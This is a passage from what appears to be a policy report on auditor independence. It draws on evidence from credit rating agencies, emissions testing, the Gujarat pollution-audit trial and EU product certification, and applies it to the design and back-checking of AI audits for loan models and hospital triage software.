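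The FMA's reviews of bank audits offer some support for the value of expert knowledge, but not for the value of advising the client. The FMA examined one large bank audit from each of three firms and rated all three good or compliant. It listed the hours senior staff had put in and the use of valuation specialists and actuaries among the possible reasons. Three audits are a very small sample, but these firms brought in expert knowledge by adding experts to the audit team.

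Some of what an adviser learns is useful with other clients. A firm that advises one hospital on triage software learns how such software tends to fail, and it can use this when it audits a second hospital that it has never advised. Only the local details, such as how the first hospital's nurses record ambulance arrivals, do not apply elsewhere. A hospital can put its local details in writing and require its adviser to brief the auditor, which would take a few days' work. The auditor would still have to check what the adviser told it, but it would not be checking its own advice.

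## Credit rating agencies that also sell advice

Rating agencies are useful for studying whether selling advice to a company biases judgments of it, because credit ratings can be checked against whether borrowers eventually repay their debts. It is rarely possible to tell whether an auditor was too lenient, because nobody learns the true state of most accounts.

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay, given as a grade from AAA down to D (default). One step on the scale, such as from A to A+, is a notch. Investors used to pay for ratings, but others could copy the list that one investor had bought. In *Dealing with the conflicts of interest of credit rating agencies*, Bush explains that around 1970 the large agencies started charging issuers, which are the companies and governments that borrow by selling bonds. This solved the copying problem and gave agencies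 access to private information. It also made them depend for income on the organisations they grade, as audit firms depend on the organisations they audit.

Agencies also sell issuers advice on managing risk, restructuring debt and dealing with regulators. One service tells a company what rating it would get if, say, it bought a competitor. The agency may then have to rate the company after the purchase, which is a self-review threat. Fitch's chief executive said in 2001 that after promising a company a top rating, "it becomes more difficult to change your mind", but Fitch launched its own version a year later.

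### What India's disclosure rule revealed

In May 2010 India's securities regulator ordered rating agencies to publish what share of their income from each issuer came from services other than ratings. *Non-rating revenue and conflicts of interest* (Baghai and Becker, 2018) uses these disclosures to identify which issuers bought advice from which agency, and matches them with ratings of 7,083 companies from 2010 to 2015. Each of the 26,760 observations is one agency's rating of one company in one year, and in 1,165 of them the company was also paying the agency for other services.

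Companies that paid for advice had ratings about three notches higher than others in the same industry. Most of that gap comes from strong companies buying more advice rather than from favoritism. Companies had paid for advice in 31% of cases with AAA ratings, but in less than 1% of cases with ratings below investment grade. Investment grade means BBB− or higher, and many investors must stay within that range.

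Baghai and Becker therefore compared ratings of the same company in the same year. If two agencies rate a steelmaker and only one sells it advice, the steelmaker's profits and debts can't explain why one rating is higher, because they are the same for both agencies. Baghai and Becker also adjusted for whether an agency was more generous than its competitors to all companies that year. On average, an agency that sold a company other services rated it 0.3 notches higher than agencies that did not. The average would be the same if three in ten such ratings were one notch too high and the rest were correct.

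The gap grew with the amount paid. A company paying the average, about 1.65 million rupees (roughly US$24,000), got a rating an estimated 0.35 to 0.4 notches higher than if it had paid nothing.

The gap was also larger where one notch could determine which investors may hold a bond. Indian mutual funds may buy bonds rated BBB− or better, and the corporate bonds held by pension insurers must be rated at least AA−. Among companies with split ratings, at least one of them just below one of these thresholds, the gap was about one full notch. Baghai and Becker urge caution about this result because they used the ratings themselves to select the group. Still, an AI assessor faces a similar temptation to be lenient when a model's error rate is just over the legal limit.

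### Bias or better information?

An agency that advises a company might rate it higher because the agency has learned something good about the company. The advice might even make the company safer in a way that other agencies have not noticed yet.

Both explanations imply that the higher ratings were correct. If so, a company rated BBB by an agency that also advises it should default no more often than any other company rated BBB. Baghai and Becker tested this on 18,707 observations from 2010 to 2014. But among companies with the same rating, those that paid for other services were 1.1 to 1.5 percentage points more likely to default within a year. This difference is substantial, because the average default rate was 3.8%.

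For investment-grade companies, the difference was about 0.7 percentage points, compared with an average of 1.3%. For weaker companies, it was about 12 points, compared with an average of 8.3%, but fewer than 50 observations in that group involved a payment, so that estimate is very uncertain.

The default test is good evidence that the ratings were too high, but it does not show why. Baghai and Becker could not tell whether agencies were in effect selling better ratings or whether issuers used the consulting to learn how to game the agencies' models. They also found no evidence of an explicit deal.

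A third possibility is that an agency is simply too optimistic about a company, and the company rewards it with a consulting contract. The ratings and defaults would look much the same, but the contract would not have caused the optimism, so banning such contracts would not remove it. One year's payments did predict the next year's ratings, which is consistent with the money coming first, but agencies and issuers have relationships that last for years, and the data cover only six years.

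The default test is weaker than the rating comparison in one respect. A company that defaults does so whichever agency rated it, so the test has to compare different companies, and those heading for trouble may be the ones that buy restructuring advice. That would explain their defaults, but not why the agency that sold them the advice, and presumably knew about the trouble, gave them the higher rating.

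The comparison also depends on a small part of the data. Only 5,141 observations come from companies with more than one rating in the same year, and 562 of those involved a payment. A company that pays for several ratings may care more about its grade than others do. The effect was less consistent among banks and other financial companies than in the rest of the sample.

The study shows that internal separation was not enough. Indian agencies sold advice through subsidiaries, with "firewalls" meant to keep consultants away from rating analysts. Business Standard's *Raters need a Swachh Abhiyan* reports that all the agencies said these firewalls took care of the conflict, but companies that bought advice still received higher ratings. Staff can know that a large client matters to their employer without seeing a consulting contract.

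The Norwegian study of private-company audits, by contrast, found no sign that high fees made auditors lenient. The results may differ partly because the studies could detect different things. An auditor either warns that a company may fail or does not, but a rating can go up by one notch without anyone being able to call it wrong. Many judgements about AI systems, such as whether a hospital's tests of its triage software were "adequate", are more like the rating than the warning.

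### Israel's two agencies

India had at least five active rating agencies. Israel, with about ten million people, has had two main ones, so it is a closer comparison for a country with only a few AI assessors.

Maalot, the older agency, began in 1991 with the support of the securities regulator, the finance ministry and the stock exchange. An early company profile in Globes, an Israeli business newspaper, lists nine major banks and financial institutions as its owners, so its owners had a strong interest in the bond market. The American agency S&P agreed to buy all of Maalot in late 2007. The second agency, Midroog, opened in 2003 with Moody's as a partner. Moody's started with 10% and took control with 51% in January 2008, according to Globes' *Moody's raises stake in local ratings co Midroog to 51%* (2008).

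Midroog grew quickly. Its chairman said in 2005 that Midroog and Maalot were splitting new business equally, though Maalot still had more of the older clients (Globes' *Moody’s ups stake in Israeli rating co Midroog* (2005)). This estimate comes from one of the two competitors and is more than twenty years old.

Israel had little direct regulation of rating agencies until 2014. A law passed that year requires agencies to register, gives the Israel Securities Authority power to supervise and fine them, and deals with their liability to investors (Steinman and Tagrin, 2014). Since April 2015, agencies have also had to disclose information about their main clients, including the other services those clients buy (Global Compliance News). The business group IBCC noted that under the bill the authority would not interfere with the content of ratings or the methods behind them. A regulator with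 that limit can punish an agency for failing to disclose a conflict of interest, but will have trouble acting against it for giving an overly generous rating.

Both agencies took part openly in making the law. The Knesset's *פרוטוקול מס' 146 מישיבת ועדת הכלכלה* (2013) lists the chief executives of Maalot and Midroog among those attending a parliamentary committee's session on the bill in December 2013. Anyone can read these minutes, whereas the Australian Treasury's meetings with Peter Collins were not public.

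The law manages conflicts of interest more than it forbids them. Midroog publishes a list of 18 types of conflict that it treats as permissible, subject to disclosure and other arrangements. It may sell other services to issuers it rates, its analysts may leave to work for a company they rated, and its directors may sit on the boards of companies it rates. Some of these conflicts are hard to avoid where the business community is small, because barring directors with any such ties might leave no candidates who understand bonds.

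Maalot can draw on its parent company for people without local ties. According to S&P Maalot's *דיווח שנתי* (2019), its annual filing to the regulator, a committee of at least three voting members decides each rating, and staff with an actual or potential conflict may not take part. The committee may include local analysts but does not have to consist of them. The compliance officer for Israel worked in Moscow, and was presumably less likely than a colleague in Tel Aviv to know the issuers socially.

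### How good Israel's ratings were

Israeli institutions invest the public's pension savings, and regulation largely confines them to bonds rated at least BBB− on the local scale. Between 2008 and 2013, 119 Israeli companies entered talks to restructure about 40 billion shekels of debt, some of it highly rated. In *The Quality of Corporate Credit Rating*, Poberejsky (2015) asked whether the rating agencies should have foreseen these restructurings.

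He compared how far the ratings of companies in Israel and the United States had fallen by the time the companies got into trouble. A bigger fall suggests that the earlier rating was too high. By this measure, Israeli agencies overrated companies by 3.76 notches on average, or 6.12 when larger debts counted for more. A standard warning score calculated from public accounts tended to worsen before the ratings did, so signs of trouble were already public.

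The notch figures are probably too high. Israeli agencies grade companies against other Israeli companies, and a local A corresponds to about BB on the global scale, six notches lower. In 2025, according to its *Credit Rating* page, Bank Hapoalim had S&P's top grade locally and BBB+ globally. A company that falls from a local A to default therefore passes through more notches than an equally risky American company falling from BB, even if both agencies are equally honest. Poberejsky also warns that the two countries define default differently. The warning scores are better evidence because they don't depend on comparing the two scales.

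The ratings did contain some information, since 18% of rated companies in his data defaulted, against 40% of unrated ones. But *The (un)informative value of credit rating announcements in small markets*, by Afik, Feinstein and Galil, found that announcements of Israeli rating changes gave investors no new information, apart from downgrades in 2008 and 2009.

Those downgrades annoyed issuers. Globes' *Are rating firms once burned, twice (too) shy?* describes how Maalot, criticised for optimism during the boom, lowered the ratings of scores of companies, sometimes despite heavy pressure from them. Delek Group, an energy business, was among the companies that complained. The law article *התנהגות חברות הדירוג בעתות משבר* (2021) records that in March 2020 Midroog cut Delek's bonds in a single step from A2, comfortably investment grade, to Ca2, near the bottom of the scale. The pandemic had just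 caused demand for fuel to collapse, which could have surprised even an honest agency, so the cut does not prove that the earlier rating was lenient.

### Choosing the better of two ratings

Israeli companies could also request a rating and keep it secret after seeing it. According to *Weak signalling of bond ratings in Israel*, a third of the companies that requested one between 1992 and 2004 blocked its publication. Maalot was the only agency for most of that time, so a company could either publish Maalot's rating or go without one. Once Midroog opened, a company could get a rating from each agency and publish the better one, a practice known as rating shopping.

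Shopping for ratings inflates them even if every agency is honest. Suppose each agency is equally likely to rate a company one notch too high or one notch too low, and the agencies' mistakes are independent. A single agency's ratings are then right on average. If a company gets two ratings and publishes the higher, the published rating is too low only when both agencies err downwards, which happens a quarter of the time. The average error is therefore 3/4 − 1/4 = +0.5 notches. It rises to +0.75 with three agencies and +0.875 with four.

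Bakalyar and Galil (2011), in *Rating Shopping and Rating Inflation*, looked for inflated ratings in Israel from 2004 to 2009 and found a different problem at each of two agencies. Midroog gave systematically higher ratings. Maalot seems to have been stricter, since companies it rated had stronger accounts than companies with the same grade from Midroog. But issuers could choose when to use Maalot, and its published ratings were inflated too. Companies rated by Maalot alone were more likely to be downgraded later, as one would expect if many of them had picked Maalot because it happened to rate them generously.

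Even a strict assessor's published reports can mislead the public when clients choose which ones to release. If a bank privately commissions two assessments of its loan model and publishes only the favourable one, an applicant who was refused a loan sees a good report from a careful firm and has no way of knowing about the other.

### Does a new competitor raise standards?

A government with two or four assessors will naturally consider licensing more. American politicians and regulators considered the same remedy for credit ratings, a market that Moody's and S&P dominated for decades. Then a third agency, Fitch, grew into a serious competitor. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) uses Fitch's growth to test whether Moody's and S&P behaved differently where they faced more competition. The test was possible because Fitch's share of ratings rose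 at different times and speeds in different industries between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s.

Ratings from Moody's and S&P became less reliable as Fitch's market share grew. The ratings rose, which alone could have meant that they had been too harsh before. But their link to the interest rates that investors demanded also weakened, and they became worse at predicting defaults. If the higher ratings had been more accurate, both should have improved.

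Fitch did not choose its industries at random, however. If it expanded in industries whose ratings were rising anyway, its growth would appear to have caused the rise. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, adjusted for this problem and found no significant link between Fitch's market share and higher ratings. Their result casts doubt on the claim that Fitch pushed ratings up, but it is not evidence that Fitch improved their quality.

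Evidence from government bonds suggests that the effect of competition on ratings depends on which agency is the new competitor. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality?* covers government ratings from 2000 to 2016. Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share but lower ones after DBRS, a Canadian agency, did. DBRS itself appears to have been fairly lenient. Pressure from regulators weakened the tendency to inflate ratings for the sake of market share.

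Bongaerts, Cremers and Goetzmann (2009), in *Tiebreaker*, concluded that American companies mostly bought a third rating from Fitch for regulatory purposes, typically when Moody's and S&P disagreed about whether a bond was investment grade. The third rating added little information about the risk. A deployer that passed one AI assessor's review and failed another's would have the same motive for hiring a third.

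### Emissions tests in New York State

The effect of competition is easier to see in car inspections, because there are so many of them. New York State requires vehicle emissions tests and licenses private garages to do them. The driver picks the garage and pays for the test. Bennett, Pierce, Snyder and colleagues (2013) analysed 28 million tests at more than 11,000 garages in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*.

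Garages with more competitors nearby passed more vehicles, probably because they were also more likely to lose the customers whose vehicles they failed. Drivers can switch garages more easily when there are others nearby. New garages also seemed to use leniency to attract customers.

Customers whose cars failed were more likely to leave when they had more alternatives. Cleaner cars near clusters of garages could explain a higher pass rate there, but not this pattern. *Discretion and Manipulation by Experts*, by Pierce and Snyder, describes inspectors who help customers by retesting a borderline vehicle until it passes, testing a cleaner car in its place or diverting the exhaust away from the sensor.

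They also found that twenty-seven American states use many licensed private firms to run the tests, eleven run the testing stations themselves, one does both, and one licenses a single private company. Using a single company may lead to high prices and poor service, but it prevents drivers from shopping around for an easier test.

### Why customers who can leave get lenient auditors

In all these markets, the customer wants a good result, but other people need an honest one. A driver does not benefit from learning that his exhaust is dirty, and the pedestrians who breathe it do not choose the garage that tests the car. Investors do not always want accurate ratings either. Competition Policy International's *Looking at Credit Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens* quotes a passage saying that "ratings quality has surprisingly few friends", since issuers want high ratings and investors who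 already own a bond do not want it downgraded.

The financial pressure on an honest assessor depends on how easily the client can replace it. Suppose an AI assessor expects 50,000 in profit from future work for a bank. With one competitor, the bank has a 20% chance of leaving after a negative report, so honesty costs the assessor 50,000 × 0.2 = 10,000 on average. With five competitors, the chance might be 60% and the average cost 30,000. If the regulator catches one lenient report in twenty, the penalty must exceed 10,000/0.05 = 200,000 to make leniency unprofitable in the first case, and 600,000 in the second. These numbers are invented, and many assessors would be honest even at a loss. But if a government licenses more firms without strengthening its checks, it relies more on their honesty.

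In the four-firm example, 31% of deployers had at most one assessor without a disqualifying tie. A fifth firm would reduce this to 6/32, or about 19%. New assessors make it easier to find one with no ties to the deployer, but also make it easier for the deployer to find a lenient one.

Competition is more likely to help if the reader of the report, or someone acting for the reader, chooses the assessor. A health ministry that hires assessors to test hospitals' triage software has no reason to prefer a lenient one, so firms would have to compete for its business on skill and price. The best test of this idea is an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, in which researchers and the state's pollution regulator assigned auditors to factories.

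It also helps if readers eventually find out who was wrong. Bond defaults are public, but this did not discipline India's agencies enough. Mistakes by an AI system are usually harder to see. A bank knows which borrowers failed to repay, but nobody knows which rejected applicants would have repaid, so an assessor may overlook discrimination without ever losing its reputation. Requiring deployers to publish every assessment they commission would at least stop them from hiding the unfavorable ones.

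Bennett and colleagues argue that leniency is a particular danger where rules restrict what firms can charge, as with emissions tests, because garages that cannot compete on price look for other ways to attract customers. A country that fixes the fee for AI audits to protect small deployers from overcharging could create the same problem, unless it also stops deployers from choosing their assessors.

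### Relief for small rating agencies in the EU

Small agencies complain, with some reason, that rules designed for Moody's and S&P keep them out of the market. The EU's main law on rating agencies, Regulation 1060/2009, lets an agency with fewer than 50 employees ask its supervisor, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), to exempt it from some requirements. The agency must show that those requirements are out of proportion to the size and complexity of its business, that it has other measures to keep its analysts independent, and that it has not stayed small to escape the rules.

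ESMA can waive four kinds of protection:

- independent directors, who must otherwise make up at least a third of the board and number at least two
- a permanent compliance department that works independently of the rest of the agency
- a separate function that reviews the agency's rating methods
- the gradual rotation of analysts, which normally stops a lead analyst from covering the same company for more than four years.

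A firm of ten people would find these rules the hardest to follow. If only two of its analysts understand banks, rotation would just alternate between them. A full-time compliance officer would be a tenth of its staff.

But the waived rules keep analysts from growing too familiar with the companies they rate, and they make somebody inside the firm responsible for objecting. At PwC Australia, risk staff at least came across a suspicious email, though they did too little about it. A ten-person firm without a compliance officer has nobody whose job is to question such an email. The exemption also depends on the agency's size rather than the importance of the company it rates, so an agency with 49 staff could qualify while rating a country's largest bank.

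Exempt agencies must still obey the rules on clients and money. They may not advise a company they rate on its legal structure, assets, liabilities or activities, which would rule out much of the consulting that Indian agencies sold. They can sell more general products such as market forecasts. They must also report which issuers came to them for a preliminary rating, whether or not the issuer then bought a final one. Israeli companies could hide an unwelcome rating, but under this rule investors can at least see that an issuer tried another agency first.

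Agencies must also name any rated client that supplies more than 5% of their revenue. For an agency that earns €2 million a year, that means any rated client paying more than €100,000. EthiFinance Ratings declared in *Rated entities from which the Agency received more than 5 %* (2026) that it had no such client. The rule suits small firms because it costs almost nothing to follow and they are the most likely to depend on a single client.

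For AI assessors, the EU's choice of what to relax seems broadly sensible. A ban on advising the auditee requires no extra staff, though in a market of four firms the income lost by turning down work may hurt. The internal protections are more expensive. Maalot got its compliance officer from its parent company abroad, which suggests that a small firm need not go without such protections entirely. Independent local assessors have no parent company, but several could share an outside reviewer, provided that the reviewer was not also a competitor.

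## Pollution audits in Gujarat and who picks and pays the auditor

The best test of what happens when auditees stop choosing and paying their auditors comes from factories in western India. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report a two-year trial they ran with the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state's regulator. A lottery assigned half the plants to use auditors they had not chosen and did not pay, while the rest went on hiring and paying their own. Because assignment was random, later differences between the two groups are very likely due to the auditing system rather than the kind of plant.

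### Audits for less than the cost of the tests

In 1995 farmers took the state government to court for failing to keep industrial waste out of an irrigation canal. The Gujarat High Court responded by ordering outside audits of polluting industries, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from 3ie, which helped fund the field trial. Auditors visited each plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the pollution in its waste water and boiler chimney, and sent a yearly report to the plant and the regulator.

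Gujarat already had strict rules on paper for accrediting, rotating and penalising auditors. Audit teams needed a new certificate from the regulator every two years, no team could audit more than 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The regulator could strike off an auditor for an inaccurate report. But plants still chose their auditors and paid them directly.

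Control plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (US$480) for an audit. A proper audit of a typical textile plant, the most common kind in the trial, cost about 40,000 rupees to carry out. Many auditors were therefore probably skipping some measurements. Before the trial began, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the audit reports were unreliable, and the regulator gave the reports little more than a formal review.

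### What the trial changed

The trial covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities, and put 233 of them under the new system. The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each of these plants. They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, whatever the report concluded. The fee was enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.

They also arranged back-checks of a random 20% of the auditors' readings. Staff from engineering colleges visited unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks, to measure the same pollutants at the same places. The auditors knew how likely a back-check was but not when it would happen. The colleges held certificates for a different class of plant, so they never competed with the auditors they were checking.

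In the second year, pay depended on accuracy, though the average stayed at 45,000 rupees per audit. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the back-checks got 52,500 rupees, the next quarter got 40,000 and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

The researchers had raised the money in the pool, so plants under the new system got their audits free. A permanent scheme would need another source of funding, such as a levy on every organisation that needs an audit. A levy would protect the auditor's independence as long as the amount did not depend on the auditor's conclusion.

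### Readings just under the limit

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also sent back-checkers to some of the control plants, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported particulates (dust and soot in chimney gases) above the legal limit at only 7% of control plants, while the back-checks found them above it at 59%.

Auditors had also reported 73% of control plants at between 75% and 100% of the pollution limit, but only 19% of the back-check readings fell in that range. If plants had been controlling their pollution to stay just within the limit, the back-checks would have clustered there too. The auditors seem to have been making up passing readings that were high enough to look real.

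Across all pollutants, auditors at control plants reported about 84% of readings as within the limits, compared with 56% in the back-checks. The new system reduced this gap from 29 percentage points to about 5. Some false reporting remained, since auditors under the new system reported 39% of particulate readings as just under the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) lower at plants under the new system than at control plants. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from J-PAL, the research network behind the trial, puts the reduction at 28%. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty control plants enlarge the 0.21 estimate,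 which drops to between 0.11 and 0.14 if their readings are capped.

The dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from the regulator, made most of the pollution cuts, so the share of readings within the legal limits hardly rose. The regulator threatened to close the plant or cut off its utilities in over 70% of cases where its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where pollution was less than 50% over the limit.

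### The same firms under both systems

Nine of the 42 audit firms worked under both systems at once in the first year, as did 15 of the 34 in the second. If the new system's only effect had been to attract more honest firms, these firms should have reported the same way under both.

Duflo and colleagues compared each audit firm's readings under the two systems and found that those at plants under the new system were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance than those at control plants. Across all auditors, the difference was 15 points. Plants under the new system were, if anything, becoming cleaner, so if all the auditing had been honest, their readings should have been more likely to show compliance.

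A stricter test, which compares each firm's readings with back-checks at the same plants, also suggests that the new system reduced under-reporting, but the evidence is weaker. The estimated reduction was about 0.15 standard deviations, and a difference that large would arise by chance about 12% of the time if the system had no effect. This test had far less data because it could use only the plants that back-checkers had visited.

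The comparison also tracks firms rather than individual auditors, so a firm with several teams could have sent its most careful people to the plants where back-checks were likely. Even then, the firm already employed those people and had been using them differently.

The trial's most encouraging result for a country short of AI assessors is that Gujarat got more truthful reports without finding new audit firms. But Gujarat's auditors already knew how to measure soot, and their main failing was that they did not measure it or did not report what they found. Assessors who do not know how to test a loan model will not learn how to do it just because their incentives improve.

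### Why the changes may not work separately

The researchers introduced the changes together, so the trial cannot show how much each one contributed, but there are some clues about the bonus and the back-checks. Reported pollution under the new system jumped at the start of the second year, when accuracy pay began. At control plants, audit firms that had recently had a back-check became more accurate, presumably because they realised another might follow. This evidence is weaker than the main result because the researchers did not randomise who got the bonus or when.

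Duflo and colleagues also argue that the parts depend on one another:

- If plants still choose their auditors, paying from a pool leaves them free to shop for a lenient one.
- If nobody checks the readings, auditors can pocket a higher fee and go on inventing them.
- If the fee does not cover the cost of the tests, an assigned auditor still has a reason to skip them.

The trial tested remedies for self-interest and intimidation but not for self-review, because it did not compare auditors who had designed a plant's filters with auditors who had not. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) finds that having a public body appoint private AI auditors reduces conflicts of interest, but that one remains if the auditee also buys other services from the auditor. A random draw must therefore leave out firms with disqualifying ties. Gujarat had dozens of firms to draw from, but in a market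 with only four, few may remain after those exclusions.

AI audits may also need longer assignments. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning an auditor for more than a year when it has to spend time learning a client's books. An AI assessor that needs weeks to understand a hospital's data would waste much of that effort if a new draw replaced it every year.

### Gujarat without the back-checks

The regulator's leadership approved the reforms in 2012, but the changes needed the court's permission and began only in 2015. Software now assigns auditors at random, and plants pay a fixed price. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* announced that the new guidelines also required someone to double-check the auditors' work. Yet four years later, 3ie found that officials were still only reading the audit reports and nobody was going back to plants to repeat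 the measurements. A former official told 3ie that the state had taken up "only a few of the suggestions which were practicable". 3ie thought that a shortage of staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors, might explain why the repeat measurements were left out.

India's national auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), later examined 26 audit reports from 2017–18 and 2018–19. *Other important issues*, a chapter of CAG's 2022 report on air pollution in Gujarat, records that some chimney readings did not match the regulator's inspections or the plants' continuous monitors. The regulator had not asked auditors about missing emissions data, and the public could not see the audit reports.

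These mismatches do not prove that auditors went back to lying, because pollution changes from day to day and CAG does not give the size or direction of the differences or compare them with reports from before 2015. A back-check could have settled this kind of discrepancy, but the regulator was badly placed to do more back-checks, with 105 of its 513 posts vacant in 2021 and far more permits to supervise than a decade earlier.

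India adopted national rules on environmental audits in August 2025. The Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) requires auditors to be assigned at random and bars them from checking their own work, such as an environmental plan they prepared. It leaves fees to later guidelines. Mongabay India's *external auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) notes that the rules do not mention the conflict of interest payment can create. If an auditor and a government official disagree about a plant, the official's report prevails, but this helps only if an official has inspected the plant.

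### Raji and colleagues' proposal for AI audits

*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) uses the Gujarat trial to argue that AI companies should not pick and pay their own auditors. It describes two sellers of hiring software that had too much influence over their audits. Pymetrics helped frame the questions its auditors asked, and HireVue controlled the scope of its audit and how the results reached the public.

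They suggest that a regulator or an accreditation body choose the auditor, or that a central fund pay the auditor. They also propose an oversight board, modelled on the one that supervises company auditors in the United States. The board would monitor AI auditors and set standards for their work. It could also decide whether to require rotation, punish auditors who break the rules, and stop them from selling other services to those they audit.

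The trial does not show that either assignment or a central fund would be enough on its own. Raji and colleagues cite it as evidence that auditors were more accurate when a common pool paid them, but those auditors were also randomly assigned and subject to back-checks. If a bank could choose any assessor and send the bill to a fund, an assessor that wanted to be chosen again would still have a reason to please the bank. In New Zealand's system for public bodies, the Auditor-General appoints the auditor and the public body pays. This removes the auditee's choice of auditor, which probably matters more than changing who pays.

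Raji and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is selective and that one safeguard may work only alongside another. Changing who pays the auditor is also not yet routine. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) say that alternative ways of paying auditors of the most advanced AI developers still need to be explored urgently. They also call for an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation. Such a body would need a way to check whether an auditor had reported truthfully, which in Gujarat meant measuring the pollution again.

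### How to back-check an audit of a loan model

Suppose a regulator lets a bank use a loan model only if its error rates for men and women differ by less than two percentage points. An assessor tests the model on past borrowers, whose repayments the bank knows, and reports a gap of 1.5 points. A back-checker could test that claim in three steps.

The first is to get the same model that the assessor tested. Unlike smoke from a chimney, a model can stay exactly as it was on the day of the audit, but only if somebody saves it. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), a study of how people and AI agents can audit together, recommends recording which versions of the system and of any auditing agents produced each result. If an outside supplier updates the bank's model without keeping the old one, the back-checker may be able to check the assessor's arithmetic but not the model's answers.

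Next, the back-checker runs the saved model on the assessor's own test file. A typical loan model gives the same score to the same application every time, so the gap should again be 1.5 points. A different answer means someone made a mistake or invented the result. This check would catch the AI equivalent of Gujarat's made-up soot readings, and it needs no new data.

It would not catch an assessor that left awkward cases out of the file. To do so, the back-checker has to draw a fresh sample of borrowers, and its results may differ from the assessor's by chance. Suppose the true error rate is about 10% for both sexes and each test uses 1,000 men and 1,000 women. The standard error of the gap between the sexes, its typical chance variation, is √(2 × 0.1 × 0.9/1,000), or 1.3 points. The gaps found by two honest assessors using separate samples could easily differ by up to 3.7 points, almost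 twice the legal limit. With 20,000 men and 20,000 women in each test, that difference falls to about 0.8 points, but a bank in a small country may not have that many borrowers.

The regulator can partly get around this by looking at many audits together. Honest errors should fall on both sides of the back-check results and roughly cancel out. If one assessor's reported gaps are nearly always smaller than the back-checked ones, the pattern is probably not due to chance. The regulator can also ask how the assessor chose its test file, which may reveal more than a small new sample would.

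A regulator could reasonably start by back-checking a fifth of audits, as in Gujarat. In the earlier example of an assessor with one competitor, a regulator that caught one lenient report in twenty needed a penalty above 200,000 to make leniency unprofitable. If it back-checked one report in five and always recognised leniency, a penalty above 50,000 would be enough.

However, a back-check has the same blind spots as the original test. Neither can show whether the applicants the bank refused would have repaid. The back-check also confirms only what was true of the saved version of the model. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to an AI system can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks, so the regulator needs to know whether the bank is still using the model the assessor tested.

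### How to back-check a judgement about governance

Suppose a hospital uses software to sort emergency patients, and an assessor has concluded that human oversight of it is "adequate". The back-checker has no reading to repeat, but can start by checking the facts in the report. If the assessor reports interviewing ten nurses, the back-checker can telephone three of them. If the report includes a figure of 40 occasions in March when nurses overrode the software, the hospital's logs should contain those overrides. Brundage and colleagues treat governance as one of the parts of an AI organisation that change more slowly, so much of this evidence should still be available some weeks later.

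The regulator could check the judgement itself by giving the same evidence to a second assessor without revealing the first one's conclusion. A disagreement between the two may not mean that either was dishonest. Raji and colleagues cite research in which food safety inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time about how to apply the health code. A randomised trial showed that training and peer review made these inspections more accurate and consistent.

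*When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026) reports an example from AI testing in which a language model reclassified 70 rule violations using written definitions, without seeing the original labels. It agreed with the original labels on 40 of the 42 mechanical violations, such as a value outside the permitted range, but on only 2 of the 28 that required interpretation. A human expert with more context might have done better, but the gap suggests that written criteria alone do not make judgements repeatable.

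With so much honest disagreement, a regulator would need many back-checks to identify a lenient assessor. Suppose honest assessors disagree with the second opinion 30% of the time and a lenient one disagrees 50% of the time. If the regulator back-checks ten audits by each and suspends anyone with five or more disagreements, it will suspend 15% of the honest assessors and miss 38% of the lenient ones. If it back-checks one audit in five, each assessor would have to complete 50 audits to provide those ten back-checks, which could take years in a small country.

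The direction of the disagreements is more informative than their number. If the second assessors are not unusually strict, an honest assessor should be stricter than them about as often as it is more lenient. Such an assessor would have only about a 1% chance (11/1,024) of being the more lenient one in at least nine out of ten disagreements. Ten disagreements still take a long time to collect, so the regulator might back-check governance audits more often than tests of error rates.

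It could also replace some judgements with facts. For example, instead of requiring "adequate" oversight, it could require nurses to correct the software in at least 18 of 20 staged emergencies, a test that a back-checker could repeat. But Raji and colleagues warn that very detailed standards can turn auditing into box-ticking, and nurses who pass a staged test may still defer to the software on a busy night. Someone will have to judge whether they do. It is especially important that the hospital does not choose that person, because a back-check is least able to expose leniency in this kind of judgement.

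## European product certification and the use of foreign assessors

The European Union lets manufacturers choose and pay their own certifiers, as Gujarat's factories did before the reform, but gives them a much larger pool to choose from. A manufacturer can hire a certifier in another member state, and the certificate is valid throughout the EU, so a country with no qualified certifier can rely on one elsewhere in the EU. The EU has used this system for medical devices since the 1990s and is now extending it to some kinds of AI.

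### How notified bodies work

A notified body is a certifier that a member state has designated to check products against EU law. Usually a national accreditation body checks whether the certifier is competent and impartial. A public authority then designates the certifier and informs the European Commission and the other member states. According to *Notification*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, only certifiers that have been through this procedure may assess products under the EU's AI Act.

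The manufacturer signs a contract with a notified body and pays its fees. For a typical medical device, the notified body reads the technical file, inspects the manufacturer's quality controls and makes follow-up visits. Once it has the certificate, the manufacturer can put the CE mark on the product and sell it throughout the EU. A company in Malta could hire HTCert in Cyprus, which is listed in *Member list on August 4th, 2026* (2026) by Team-NB, the trade association for notified bodies that certify medical devices.

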